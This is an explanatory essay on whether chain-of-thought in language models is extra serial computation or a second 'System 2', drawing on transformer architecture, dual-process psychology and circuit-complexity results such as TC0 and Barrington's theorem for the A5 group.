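# Chain-of-thought in language models: added serial computation or a second cognitive system?

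## How does a language model reason in words, and what are System 1 and System 2?

Chain-of-thought is intermediate text that a language model writes, and then reads back, before it answers. Language models are neural networks that continue text one small piece at a time, and most of them can attempt a problem with or without chain-of-thought. Given 17 × 24, a model may give a direct answer, which is 408 with no chain-of-thought before it. Or it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, add the two, and then give 408.

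A good model will usually get a product this small right whether or not it writes out its steps. Writing them out makes more difference on harder problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models cannot complete some tasks unless they write out their reasoning.

People disagree about why the writing helps. In a common description taken from psychology, the bare 408 resembles an intuition, the work of a fast "System 1", and the worked solution resembles deliberation, the work of a slow "System 2". The competing description is that the same network produced every word of both replies in the same way, and the longer reply simply gave it more runs, each of which could use what earlier runs had written. Judging between these descriptions takes some knowledge of how a network produces a word and of what psychologists have meant by the two systems.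 The meaning of those terms is less settled than their popularity suggests.

### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Vocabularies of a hundred thousand tokens or more are common, and a short number such as 408 is often a single token. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, typically several dozen, each of which revises them. How a layer revises the vectors depends on the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers.

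Inside a layer, the operation that brings information from one place in the text to another is attention. For every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token at position t with the keys of that token and of all the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

output(t) = Σ w(t,s) · v(s), summed over all positions s up to t, where w(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d)

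Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the number of entries in a key. If the text so far ends in "340 + 68 =", attention at the equals sign can put large weights on the tokens for 340 and 68 and bring in information from their value vectors. A layer also contains a small feed-forward network. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this network works on each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions.

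A forward pass is one run of the input through all the network's layers, and it yields the next token. At the top of the stack, the network uses the vector at the last position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. The program that runs the model then picks one, either the likeliest or a random one weighted by those probabilities. For the worked version of 17 × 24 the procedure goes roughly like this:

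1. The tokens of the question enter together and climb the layers side by side. The program picks the first token of the reply, say "17", and appends it to the text.
2. A new pass takes the lengthened text as its input and yields "×", which the program appends in turn. Further passes yield "20", "=" and "340".
3. The model writes out 17 × 4 = 68 in the same manner.
4. By the time the reply has reached "340 + 68 =", both partial products stand in the input just like the words the user typed, and the next pass has only an addition left to do.

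To answer directly, the model has to produce 408 in its first pass after the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole reply as one large circuit made of copies of the same network, where each copy takes in the prompt and the outputs of all earlier copies.

In practice, programs store the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new token. This works because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so appending another token doesn't change them. Only the new token has to pass through the layers. At each layer, the model compares the new token's query with the stored keys to compute a weighted average of the stored values. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if the model had processed the whole text again.

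Each step therefore passes more than the written token to later steps. The stored keys and values often contain a thousand numbers or more for each token at each layer, and they can hold partial results that don't appear in the text. Something the network computed while producing "20" may still be useful ten tokens later.

However, such results can only travel up through the layers. Layer 10 computes its keys and values from the vectors that layer 9 passes up, and only layer 10 uses them when processing later tokens. It then passes its output to layer 11. A result from layer 40 can therefore never reach layer 10 through stored keys and values, however much text follows. In a model with L layers, a chain of dependent steps that runs only through stored keys and values can climb at most L layers, regardless of the text's length.

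The last layer's output determines the choice of a token, and that token enters the first layer on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that, in an ordinary transformer, results from late layers reach early layers only through the written text, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to go through it at some point. This conclusion does not hold for experimental designs that feed back a vector instead of a token. Choosing one token out of a hundred thousand conveys at most about 17 bits. The first layer can receive the number 340, for example, but the intermediate work behind it stays in the stored keys and values, where only the layers above can use it. Mathematicians have proved limits on what a single pass can compute, but the layout of the network already shows why a written token could matter to the computation as well as to the reader.

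### Prompted and trained chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique. Korbak and colleagues trace it to papers from 2021 and 2022, which showed that models did better on many problems when the prompt got them to reason aloud, for instance by including worked solutions or asking for a step-by-step answer. Developers had trained those models to produce text that looks helpful and harmless, but not specifically to reason this way. The same training pressure applied to the intermediate steps as to the rest of the output.

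A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores the final answers, and training updates the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program doesn't score the intermediate text, so training changes that text only because some ways of writing it lead to right answers more often. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues compare it to the activations, the numbers inside the network, which training also shapes only through their effect on the outcome. The text of a reasoning model may therefore serve the computation in ways that prompted text does not, and it need not be tidy or polite. The model still produces it in the same way, generating one token per pass through the network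 and appending each token to the text before the next pass.

With many current models, a user or developer can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The initial difference can be as small as an instruction or a marker in the input, which leads the model to begin with either its reasoning or its answer. If such a model has a second system, it must be somewhere in the same weights that produce the direct answers.

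### The two systems in psychology

The idea that people think in two ways is very old. Evans's *Dual process theories* finds it in Greek philosophy and in Freud, and holds that none of the late twentieth-century authors who presented it as new originated it. In the study of reasoning, the idea can be traced fairly definitely to a 1975 paper by the British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans about a puzzle with four cards.

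Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and without a 3 could break the rule. About one person in ten chooses correctly. Most people choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, recalls that participants showed no awareness of matching and justified their choices by the instruction to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that people were consciously rationalizing choices that had unconscious causes. In a follow-up experiment, they told different groups that different solutions were correct,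 and people tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, generally with high confidence. In this early form of the theory, the deliberate process explained answers after people had chosen them and did little to improve them.

Later theories gave deliberation a more useful job, and much of the evidence came from arguments whose logic conflicts with what people believe. One such argument is that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that in three experiments from 1983, 71% of participants accepted such arguments as valid, while only 56% accepted valid arguments with conclusions that were hard to believe. When people have to hurry, or hold something else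 in memory at the same time, they rely more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich argue that if hurry merely made the task harder, people would guess more and make more random errors. Instead, their logical accuracy falls and their beliefs influence them more. To Evans and Stanovich, this indicates that the pressure suppresses one kind of processing and leaves another intact.

Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral headings for a dozen or so existing theories. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick applied them to judgements of probability in 2002. On their account, System 1 quickly suggests an answer, and System 2 either endorses it, often without much care, or replaces it.

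Kahneman (2011) then made the terms famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. His examples of what System 1 does automatically include answering 2 + 2, reading words on large billboards and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. System 2 takes effort and attention, and his example is calculating 17 × 24, which makes people's pupils widen while they work on it. *Scientific American* printed the book's first chapter under the title *Of 2 Minds*, with an introduction that contrasted reacting to a speeding taxi with slowly doing algebra using pencil and paper. Chain-of-thought is easy to compare with working on paper, since people who do long sums also write down intermediate results and read them back.

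Authors usually describe System 1 as fast, automatic, unconscious, associative, parallel and high in capacity, and System 2 as slow, controlled, conscious, rule-based, sequential and low in capacity. Evans also records claims that System 1 is old in evolution and shared with animals, and that System 2 is recent, uniquely human and tied to language. But he warns readers not to infer from these lists that there must be just two systems. "System 1" in particular covers many different things, from vision to practised habits. The strongest point of agreement he finds is that System 2 thinking needs access to a central working memory of limited capacity and System 1 thinking does not.

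Evans and Stanovich later turned this into a definition. They returned to the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing because "system" wrongly suggests that exactly two systems underlie all thinking. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it places little demand on working memory. Type 2 processing needs working memory and allows what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to set aside present beliefs and reason about a supposition without mistaking it for a fact. Judging the argument about cigarettes takes decoupling because one has to ignore what one knows about cigarettes. The other features on the old lists are at most typical of each type and are not part of its definition.

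| Type 1 | Type 2 | Status for Evans and Stanovich |
|---|---|---|
| Does not need working memory | Needs working memory | Defining |
| Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation | Defining |
| Fast | Slow | Typical |
| Parallel | Serial | Typical |
| High capacity | Limited capacity | Typical |
| Unconscious | Conscious | Typical |
| Associative | Rule-based | Typical |
| Biased responses | Correct responses by the standards of logic or probability | Typical |
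| Evolved early | Evolved late | Added by theories of two systems |

Under the 2013 definition, a process can be slow and serial without being Type 2, so these features of chain-of-thought may suggest System 2 but don't establish it. Working memory seems a more promising basis for the comparison. Korbak and colleagues call chain-of-thought a form of working memory, meaning a store of intermediate results that further reasoning can use. Psychologists use the term more specifically, for a general-purpose system whose capacity differs reliably between people and correlates closely with their intelligence. The shared term therefore doesn't establish whether the written text serves the same function.

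Evans and Stanovich gave up the labels but still maintain that a true dual-process theory implies that distinct cognitive and neurological systems are engaged, even if there are more than two. Psychologists still use the definition, and *Metareasoning*, a 2025 review, restates it almost unchanged. However, *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* (Türkoğlu and Demir, 2026) reports that whether the two types amount to two coherent systems remains in dispute.

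Writers on AI are not always careful about where they draw the line between System 1 and System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token and can deliberate in a chain-of-thought. It reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one pass or a few. A one-token reply of 408 is hard to place in this scheme because it comes from a language model but takes a single pass. In the dispute about chain-of-thought, the line falls within one model, between the answers it gives directly and those it works out step by step.

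On the serial-computation account, chain-of-thought helps because it lets the same mechanism take more steps that build on earlier ones, with each written result serving as input to later passes. On the dual-process reading, direct answers correspond to System 1 and chain-of-thought to System 2, so a model that starts writing out its steps has switched from something like intuition to something like deliberation.

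## What do the two accounts claim, and where do their predictions differ?

Writers who connect chain-of-thought with System 2 make different claims. Some mean only that a model using chain-of-thought behaves somewhat like a person thinking carefully. Others write as though the model contains a mechanism that it doesn't use when it answers directly. The serial-computation account conflicts much more with claims about the model's internals than with claims about its behaviour.

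### Three dual-process readings

On the separate-mechanism reading, the model has separate machinery for deliberation. This might be a group of neurons or layers that carries out written reasoning and plays little part in direct answers. The functional reading is only a claim that the two modes behave like human intuition and deliberation, whatever produces that behaviour. On the virtual-system reading, System 2 is the repeated use of System 1's machinery. Long division is similar, since it is a real procedure with its own rules, but people carry it out with the same memorized facts they use for single-digit sums.

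Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the two systems to organize *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models. They write that earlier language models operate in a manner similar to System 1, relying on fast rules of thumb, and that developers designed models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to emulate System 2. "Similar to" and "emulate" fit the functional reading, but the survey also describes reasoning models as "equipped with mechanisms for processing information step-by-step", which sounds like a stronger claim. The methods it reviews are mostly ways of building such models: searching over candidate solutions, scoring individual steps, and training by reinforcement learning. Such training could create specialized machinery, but the survey does not identify any part of a trained network that only written reasoning uses. The safest interpretation is therefore that Li and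 colleagues support the functional reading and that their remark about mechanisms is loosely worded.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies models by whether they show their reasoning steps. System-1 models respond "without showing any intermediate decision-making process", while System-2 models write out their reasoning and solve a task in stages. Chain-of-thought is therefore System 2 by definition, and a model changes class whenever a user asks it for its steps. The survey calls plain chain-of-thought weak System 2, because errors accumulate and the reasoning follows a single path. A stronger System 2 needs repeated sampling, self-correction or a search over branching solutions. The survey also counts as weak System 2 some methods that adapt a model to unfamiliar data without writing anything, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. A definition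 based on visible steps cannot explain why the steps help.

Roitman's handbook puts all ordinary language models on the System 2 side, but it uses the label only as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting designs by their computational profile, such as whether they use one pass or many. Roitman denies that the label describes human dual-process cognition inside a network. The handbook also mentions a more demanding view, which it attributes to the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, that deep learning mostly implements System 1 and that System 2 requires explicit architectural support for sequential reasoning.

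The functional reading is common in experimental work too. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions about what characters in stories believe and want. They suggest that non-reasoning models "approximate an intuitive System 1" and reasoning models a deliberative System 2. They compare different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and also two settings of one model, such as Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They note that those two settings share the same weights. They propose that future designs might pair a System 1 that suggests answers with a System 2 that verifies them, but they do not claim that existing models contain such a pair.

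Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) state the functional reading most clearly, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had AI agents shop in a simulated online grocery and varied whether the shop tried to steer them, either with a preselected product or with social influence. An agent with reasoning turned off represented System 1, and an agent with a high reasoning setting represented System 2. Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic" and do not claim that agents have the two systems. To check this setup, they confirmed that more reasoning improves performance on a standard System 2 task. That check is reasonable for their purpose, but the serial-computation account predicts the same improvement if the task takes several steps.

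Talk of modes and switches is more ambiguous, because a mode might be a distinct mechanism or just what one network does after a certain kind of input. *DyCon* (2026), which presents a method for controlling how long a model reasons, hypothesizes that a model can judge how hard a problem is and "switch its cognitive mode" accordingly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on how models reason internally, says that chain-of-thought activates a "reasoning mode", but it attributes the benefit to the extra passes through the network that each token adds.

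Two further works set a higher standard for System 2, and neither finds that ordinary language models fully meet it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls the two systems a "useful descriptive metaphor" and looks for their basis in three human brain networks: the default mode network for intuition, the central executive network for deliberation, and a salience network that controls what reaches deliberation. It accepts that reasoning models have learned to deliberate without being instructed to, but argues that they lack a salience mechanism to decide what deserves deliberation.

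Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, object that chain-of-thought is an external procedure applied to tokens, and that each token gets the same fixed amount of computation however hard the step is. They prefer a design in which the network scores a candidate prediction and revises it several times before committing to it. Their formal definition of System 2 thinking is far more permissive than this objection suggests, however. It measures the expected relative improvement in performance when a model θ uses more evaluations of its network, F, than the minimum F₀ that gives a valid prediction for input x:

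STT(x, θ, F) = E[ P(x, θ, F) / P(x, θ, F₀) − 1 ]

Here P is performance. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the formula gives 0.5, a 50% improvement. The definition doesn't depend on the source of the improvement, so a chain-of-thought that helps would count as System 2. Under this definition, the serial-computation account can explain System 2, and the two accounts would not conflict.

None of these works clearly adopts the virtual-system reading. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, come close to it for human thought. They draw on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that reasoning is a kind of intuitive inference applied to reasons. Chuma and colleagues conclude that deliberation is something the intuitive part of the mind does, not a second thing that oversees it. But they refuse to extend this to language models, whose step-by-step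 reasoning they call "more of the same generation, not a System 2 that audits it". They object that the model evaluates nothing when it writes, not that it has only one network. Philosophers have defended the virtual-system reading for human reasoning at greater length.

Few people who write about current language models openly support the separate-mechanism reading. It is still worth testing because the word "system" suggests a separate mechanism to most readers, and because Evans and Stanovich think a true dual-process theory of people implies distinct systems.

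### The serial-computation account as an argument

The serial-computation account also has no single source. Complexity theorists have worked out what written tokens add to a transformer, and critics of psychological vocabulary have questioned the comparison with human thought, but they have mostly done so separately. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. The same weights produce every token, whether the token belongs to a direct answer or to a chain-of-thought. (A fact of architecture.)
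2. One forward pass has bounded serial depth, meaning that there is a limit to how many operations can each wait for the result of the one before. (A fact of architecture, for ordinary transformers.)
3. Feeding tokens back lifts the bound, because later passes can build on what earlier passes wrote. (A fact of architecture, with mathematical proofs of what it makes possible.)
4. Chain-of-thought improves answers because trained models make use of this added depth. (An inference, which needs experiments.)
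5. Therefore no second system is needed to explain the gain. (An inference from step 4 and a preference for simpler explanations.)

The shared weights in step 1 are compatible with the separate-mechanism reading, because a network can use different parts of itself for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each layer has many small feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so the weights in use vary from token to token. Even in a model without such routing, some neurons might be active mainly during written reasoning. Step 1 also applies only within one model. GPT-4o and o3 have different weights, so any difference between them may come from training as well as from the written steps.

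For step 2, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bound for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. They counted the elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the longest chain that a single pass can contain. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the limit is 11,662. Cutting the text to about 1,000 tokens lowers it by only 140. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do much more computation in parallel but adds almost no serial depth.

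Many of the eleven thousand operations only add up long lists of numbers inside a layer, so they do not amount to eleven thousand steps of reasoning. The bound may still be high, and we cannot tell from step 2 whether a particular problem is beyond a single pass. Step 2 shows only that if a problem comes in versions that need longer and longer chains of dependent steps, some of those versions must be beyond a single pass.

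According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), feeding tokens back, as in step 3, is the only way to add depth to an ordinary transformer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this lets transformers perform serial computation they otherwise could not, especially when they have few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the added power depends heavily on how many tokens the model writes. Chain-of-thought can therefore make an important difference to what a model can compute even though the network stays the same, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) rejects the unqualified claim that it leaves a model's computational class unchanged.

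Proofs of this kind show what a transformer could do with suitable weights. They do not show that training finds those weights, or that a model that writes "17 × 20 = 340" later uses the 340. *Understanding LLM Failures* also points out that the text may be wrong and that later computation may ignore it. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, which cannot be settled by looking at the architecture.

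Some explanations that compete with step 4 have nothing to do with System 2. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) first describe direct answers as System 1 thinking and step-by-step methods as System 2. They then suggest that written reasoning may work because the model moves towards the answer in smaller steps, each of which makes the correct answer more probable. They consider this explanation independent of any interpretation in terms of human cognition. It does not mention a limit on depth, so it could apply even to a problem that a single pass is deep enough to solve, if the model saw many worked solutions and few bare answers in training. Someone can therefore reject the comparison with human deliberation without accepting that depth is the reason for the gain.

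The same holds for objections to the vocabulary. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces", because the names imply that the tokens resemble human steps and let users see how the model works. This fits well with the serial-computation account, since a token can carry a useful result without meaning anything to a human reader. *Ceiling of a Task* notes that its own argument does not require the chain to be readable or to report accurately how the model reached its answer. But Kambhampati and colleagues could be right about the names even if added depth explained little.

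The conclusion in step 5 is also narrower than "there is no System 2". It doesn't count against the functional reading, which doesn't depend on a second mechanism. A supporter of the virtual-system reading could accept all five steps if "second system" in step 5 means a second set of machinery. A model might also have specialized machinery for deliberation even though added depth would have been enough to produce the gain.

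### Six predictions

The table lists each account's predictions on six questions that experiments can address. We inferred most of them from the definitions above, because few authors have stated what result would count against their view.

| Question | Serial-computation account | Separate-mechanism reading | Functional reading | Virtual-system reading | Who expects the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
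| 1. Which tasks gain from chain-of-thought? | Tasks with many dependent steps; a tempting wrong answer makes no difference in itself | Both kinds, including short tasks with a tempting wrong answer | Both kinds, as with people | Tasks with many dependent steps; tempting ones too, if the model uses later passes to check | All four, for tasks with many dependent steps |
| 2. What is lost when the chain's content is removed? | The gain from dependent steps; any benefit of extra width stays | Little if the text only triggers deliberation, much if deliberation stores its results there | No firm expectation | The gain from dependent steps | Serial and virtual-system |
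| 3. Can depth inside the network replace text? | Yes, if the model learns to use it | Not by itself; the second mechanism must be there too | No firm expectation | Yes, since the repetition can happen inside | Serial and virtual-system |
| 4. Do gains grow with the chain length a task needs, or come from a switch? | They grow | Much of the gain comes when the mechanism switches on | Either pattern would do | They grow | Serial and virtual-system |
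| 5. Does some internal part serve written reasoning alone? | None beyond what reading back text requires | Yes | No firm expectation | None, except perhaps for starting and stopping | Serial and virtual-system |
| 6. Does a wrong first answer form and then get suppressed? | Not as a rule | Yes, where a wrong answer is tempting | Wrong direct answers become right; nothing follows about the inside | Sometimes, if later passes check an earlier answer | Separate-mechanism and virtual-system, in part |

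The serial-computation account and the virtual-system reading agree on questions 2 to 5. Experiments on those questions can provide evidence for or against a separate mechanism, but they cannot show whether the repeated use of one network should be called a System 2. The functional reading makes even fewer predictions that could prove false, mainly about tasks with a tempting wrong answer.

Two simple problems show where the views in the table differ. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, which takes only a few steps to work out. In the second problem, a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups forty times. Finding the ball requires following the swaps in order, and no wrong answer is especially tempting. This is a small case of composing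 permutations, which Li, Liu and colleagues list among the tasks that are hard for parallel computation. All the views expect chain-of-thought to help with a long enough series of swaps. They differ on the bat and ball problem, where a single pass should have enough depth and the difficulty is resisting the first answer.

According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), if chain-of-thought functions as System 2 deliberation, a longer chain should reduce bias, whatever the text contains. This is a fair test of the popular view that System 2 corrects System 1. It is a less fair test of dual-process theory as a whole, because people also deliberate to find reasons for an answer they have already chosen, as Wason and Evans found in their card experiments.

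*Understanding LLM Failures* proposes testing what the content of the reasoning contributes by giving a model the same question under five conditions. The model answers directly, after its own reasoning, after a correct chain from the experimenter, after a chain with a small error, or after irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text is especially useful because it keeps the extra tokens but removes the intermediate results.

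*Opening the Black Box* holds that extra tokens provide depth whatever they mean, since each one brings another pass through all the layers. However, *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) distinguishes tokens that a model processes in parallel, which add width, from tokens that it generates one after another, which can also add depth. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots fixed in advance, count as parallel even if the model prints them one by one. A dot carries no information about what the upper layers computed, so the lower layers cannot build on that work in the next pass. The serial-computation account therefore predicts that dots will not replace a real chain on the forty swaps, although they might help with a task that divides into many small independent parts.

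If written tokens help only by adding depth, adding depth another way should work as well. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) supports this in theory by showing that a model whose depth grows in proportion to the number of written tokens can simulate any transformer that uses them. It also shows that a shallow model with chain-of-thought cannot always imitate a deep one efficiently. One way to add depth is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing a token. If a model with added depth failed to match chain-of-thought, that would be weak evidence against the serial-computation account, because training might not have found the right weights.

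The serial-computation account is more quantitative about chain length. *Compressed Chain of Thought* argues that if each added token saves the progress of an L-layer model, a task of depth D needs about D/L added tokens. A 50-layer model would need about 12 for a task 600 steps deep. This assumes that a token can hold everything the next pass needs, which is plausible for the dense vectors used in that work. An ordinary token holds far less, so a written chain would usually have to be longer. With either kind of token, the useful length should grow with the depth of the task, whereas a switch of the kind *DyCon* describes suggests a jump once the model enters its deliberate mode.

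This is harder to test than it sounds, for two reasons. A separate System 2 that worked in series would also need more time for longer problems, so growth alone does not rule it out. The serial-computation account also predicts an abrupt change. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, accuracy without a chain should collapse once the input outgrows the network's depth. Plotted against difficulty, that collapse could look like the point at which a second system becomes necessary. An experiment to distinguish the accounts would have to vary chain length and task depth separately.

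Looking for an internal part dedicated to written reasoning raises a similar problem. Some parts of a network may fetch results from the model's own earlier text, and they would be more active when there is such text to read. The serial-computation account also requires this activity, so finding it would not distinguish the two accounts. It would be better evidence for a separate mechanism if researchers could disable a part and make written reasoning fail while direct answers to questions needing the same operations stayed intact.

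The last question comes from Kahneman and Frederick's idea that System 2 can replace an answer from System 1. A model's text sometimes appears to show this, as when it gives a result, writes "Wait" and corrects itself. But the correction might also happen before the model writes anything. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* looks for intuitive and correct answers at different layers of one pass. It uses problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vectors into predictions of the next token. If the intuitive answer appeared in early layers and the correct one replaced it in later layers, a direct answer could involve suppression too, and finding suppression in a chain-of-thought would no longer be evidence that the model had switched to a second system.

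## What does a transformer gain by reading back its own tokens?

Each token that a transformer writes and reads back starts another forward pass, which can build on the results of earlier ones. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and hardware they require, have worked out how much computational power this adds. They model a forward pass as a circuit and prove which problems such circuits can and cannot solve. These results are the mathematical core of the serial-computation account.

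### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates whose wires never form a loop. It takes bits as input, and each gate computes a new bit from those on its incoming wires. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route between an input and the output. Gates that don't depend on one another's outputs can run at the same time. With enough hardware, depth therefore determines how long the computation takes, which makes it an exact version of serial depth.

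A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length. To handle inputs of every length, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how the circuits' size and depth grow with n.

| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
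| TC⁰ | The same circuits with majority gates as well, which give 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC¹ | Circuits whose depth grows in proportion to log n, with at most two inputs to a gate | Combining a list of n rotations into one |
| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n | Finding the output of any given circuit |

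In the first three classes, the number of gates must also grow no faster than some power of n. Without that limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ family can decide parity (whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s). Nobody has proved that any of the other classes differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta from August 2026, lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Most theorists expect that the two are not equal. If they were, a fixed number of parallel rounds would be enough for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

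### Why one forward pass stays in TC⁰

To place a transformer in this scheme, we replace each part of a layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic. The hardest part is attention, which averages up to n value vectors. Suppose every number in the network has about log n bits, or around 17 for a text of 131,000 tokens. That is enough to record a position in the text or to count over the whole text. A circuit with majority gates can add n such numbers in a fixed number of levels, so the circuit for one layer has constant depth.

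Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that joining the circuits for L layers gives a circuit of constant depth, because L doesn't change when the text gets longer. Extra text only makes the circuit wider. Everything a transformer can decide in one pass therefore lies in TC⁰, as *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved. The paper traces this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at a huge scale, and predicts that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

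The bound doesn't depend much on the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that it still holds at precision far beyond what is practical. Lower precision makes a single pass weaker. Li and colleagues, in their 2024 work on inherently serial problems, consider numbers that keep the same number of bits as the text grows and are rounded after every operation, as on real hardware. A single pass can then compute only functions in AC⁰, so it can't even decide parity on long enough strings.

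TC⁰ is still large enough to include sorting and the multiplication of numbers of any length, so the bound does not imply that a model must write out its steps to compute 17 × 24. We need a problem that is probably outside TC⁰ to see what written tokens can add.

### Multiplying rotations

A regular dodecahedron is a solid with twelve five-sided faces. Sixty rotations leave it looking the same, including the one that does nothing. Doing several of these rotations in a row always has the same effect as doing one of the 60. Together with the rule for combining them, the rotations form a group called A5. Its word problem is to find the single rotation that has the same effect as a given list of n rotations done in order.

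Each rotation rearranges five cubes that fit inside the dodecahedron, so five letters in five slots can stand for the solid. The 60 rotations correspond to the arrangements that one can reach by an even number of swaps. The problem of the five cups allows single swaps as well, which gives 120 arrangements, but it is otherwise the same kind of task. Three of the rotations are enough for an example:

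- p moves the letter in slot 1 to slot 2, the one in slot 2 to slot 3, and the one in slot 3 to slot 1.
- q does the same with slots 3, 4 and 5.
- r swaps slots 1 and 2, and also swaps slots 4 and 5.

Take the list p, q, r, p and start from ABCDE. With one token for each of the 60 arrangements, a model can write one running result per token:

| Next rotation in the list | Token the model writes |
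|---|---|
| p | CABDE |
| q | CAEBD |
| r | ACEDB |
| p | EACDB |

To write each token, the model needs the previous token, the next rotation in the list and a table of 60 × 60 = 3,600 products. The work per token stays the same however long the list is.

To answer directly, the model has to combine the whole list in one pass. Order matters, since q followed by p gives EABCD and not CAEBD, so the model can't just count how often each rotation occurs. It can regroup the list, though. For example, it could combine p with q and, at the same time, r with p, and then combine the two results. Each round of pairing halves the list, so 1,024 rotations take 10 rounds instead of 1,023 steps in a row. This is why the problem lies in NC¹. But the model has a fixed number of layers, and the number of rounds grows with the list.

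Some groups have a shortcut that avoids the rounds. If every rotation turns a clock hand by some number of hours, one can add up all the hours at once and take the remainder after dividing by twelve, which is well within TC⁰. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a list of rotations from A5, which is the reason to doubt that A5 has such a shortcut.

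The main trick is to compute AND with a list of rotations p, q, p′, q′, where p′ undoes p and q′ undoes q. The list includes p and p′ only if some condition X is true, and q and q′ only if another condition Y is true. If X is false, at most q and q′ remain, and they cancel. If Y is false, p and p′ cancel in the same way. If both are true, the list turns ABCDE into AEBDC. The letters therefore end up out of place exactly when X and Y are both true.

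Like p and q, the result also moves three letters in a cycle and leaves the other two in place. With a fixed rotation before it and the reverse of that rotation after it, this list can therefore replace p or q in a larger list that computes another AND. NOT is easy to add, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4^d rotations. For depth c · log₂n, that is at most n^(2c) rotations, which is still polynomial. The construction fails for the clock hand because order makes no difference there, so p, q, p′, q′ always cancel.

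*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) states Barrington's theorem in its general form, which covers every finite group that is not "solvable". In a solvable group, nested combinations like p, q, p′, q′ cancel after a few levels. A5 is the smallest group in which they don't cancel.

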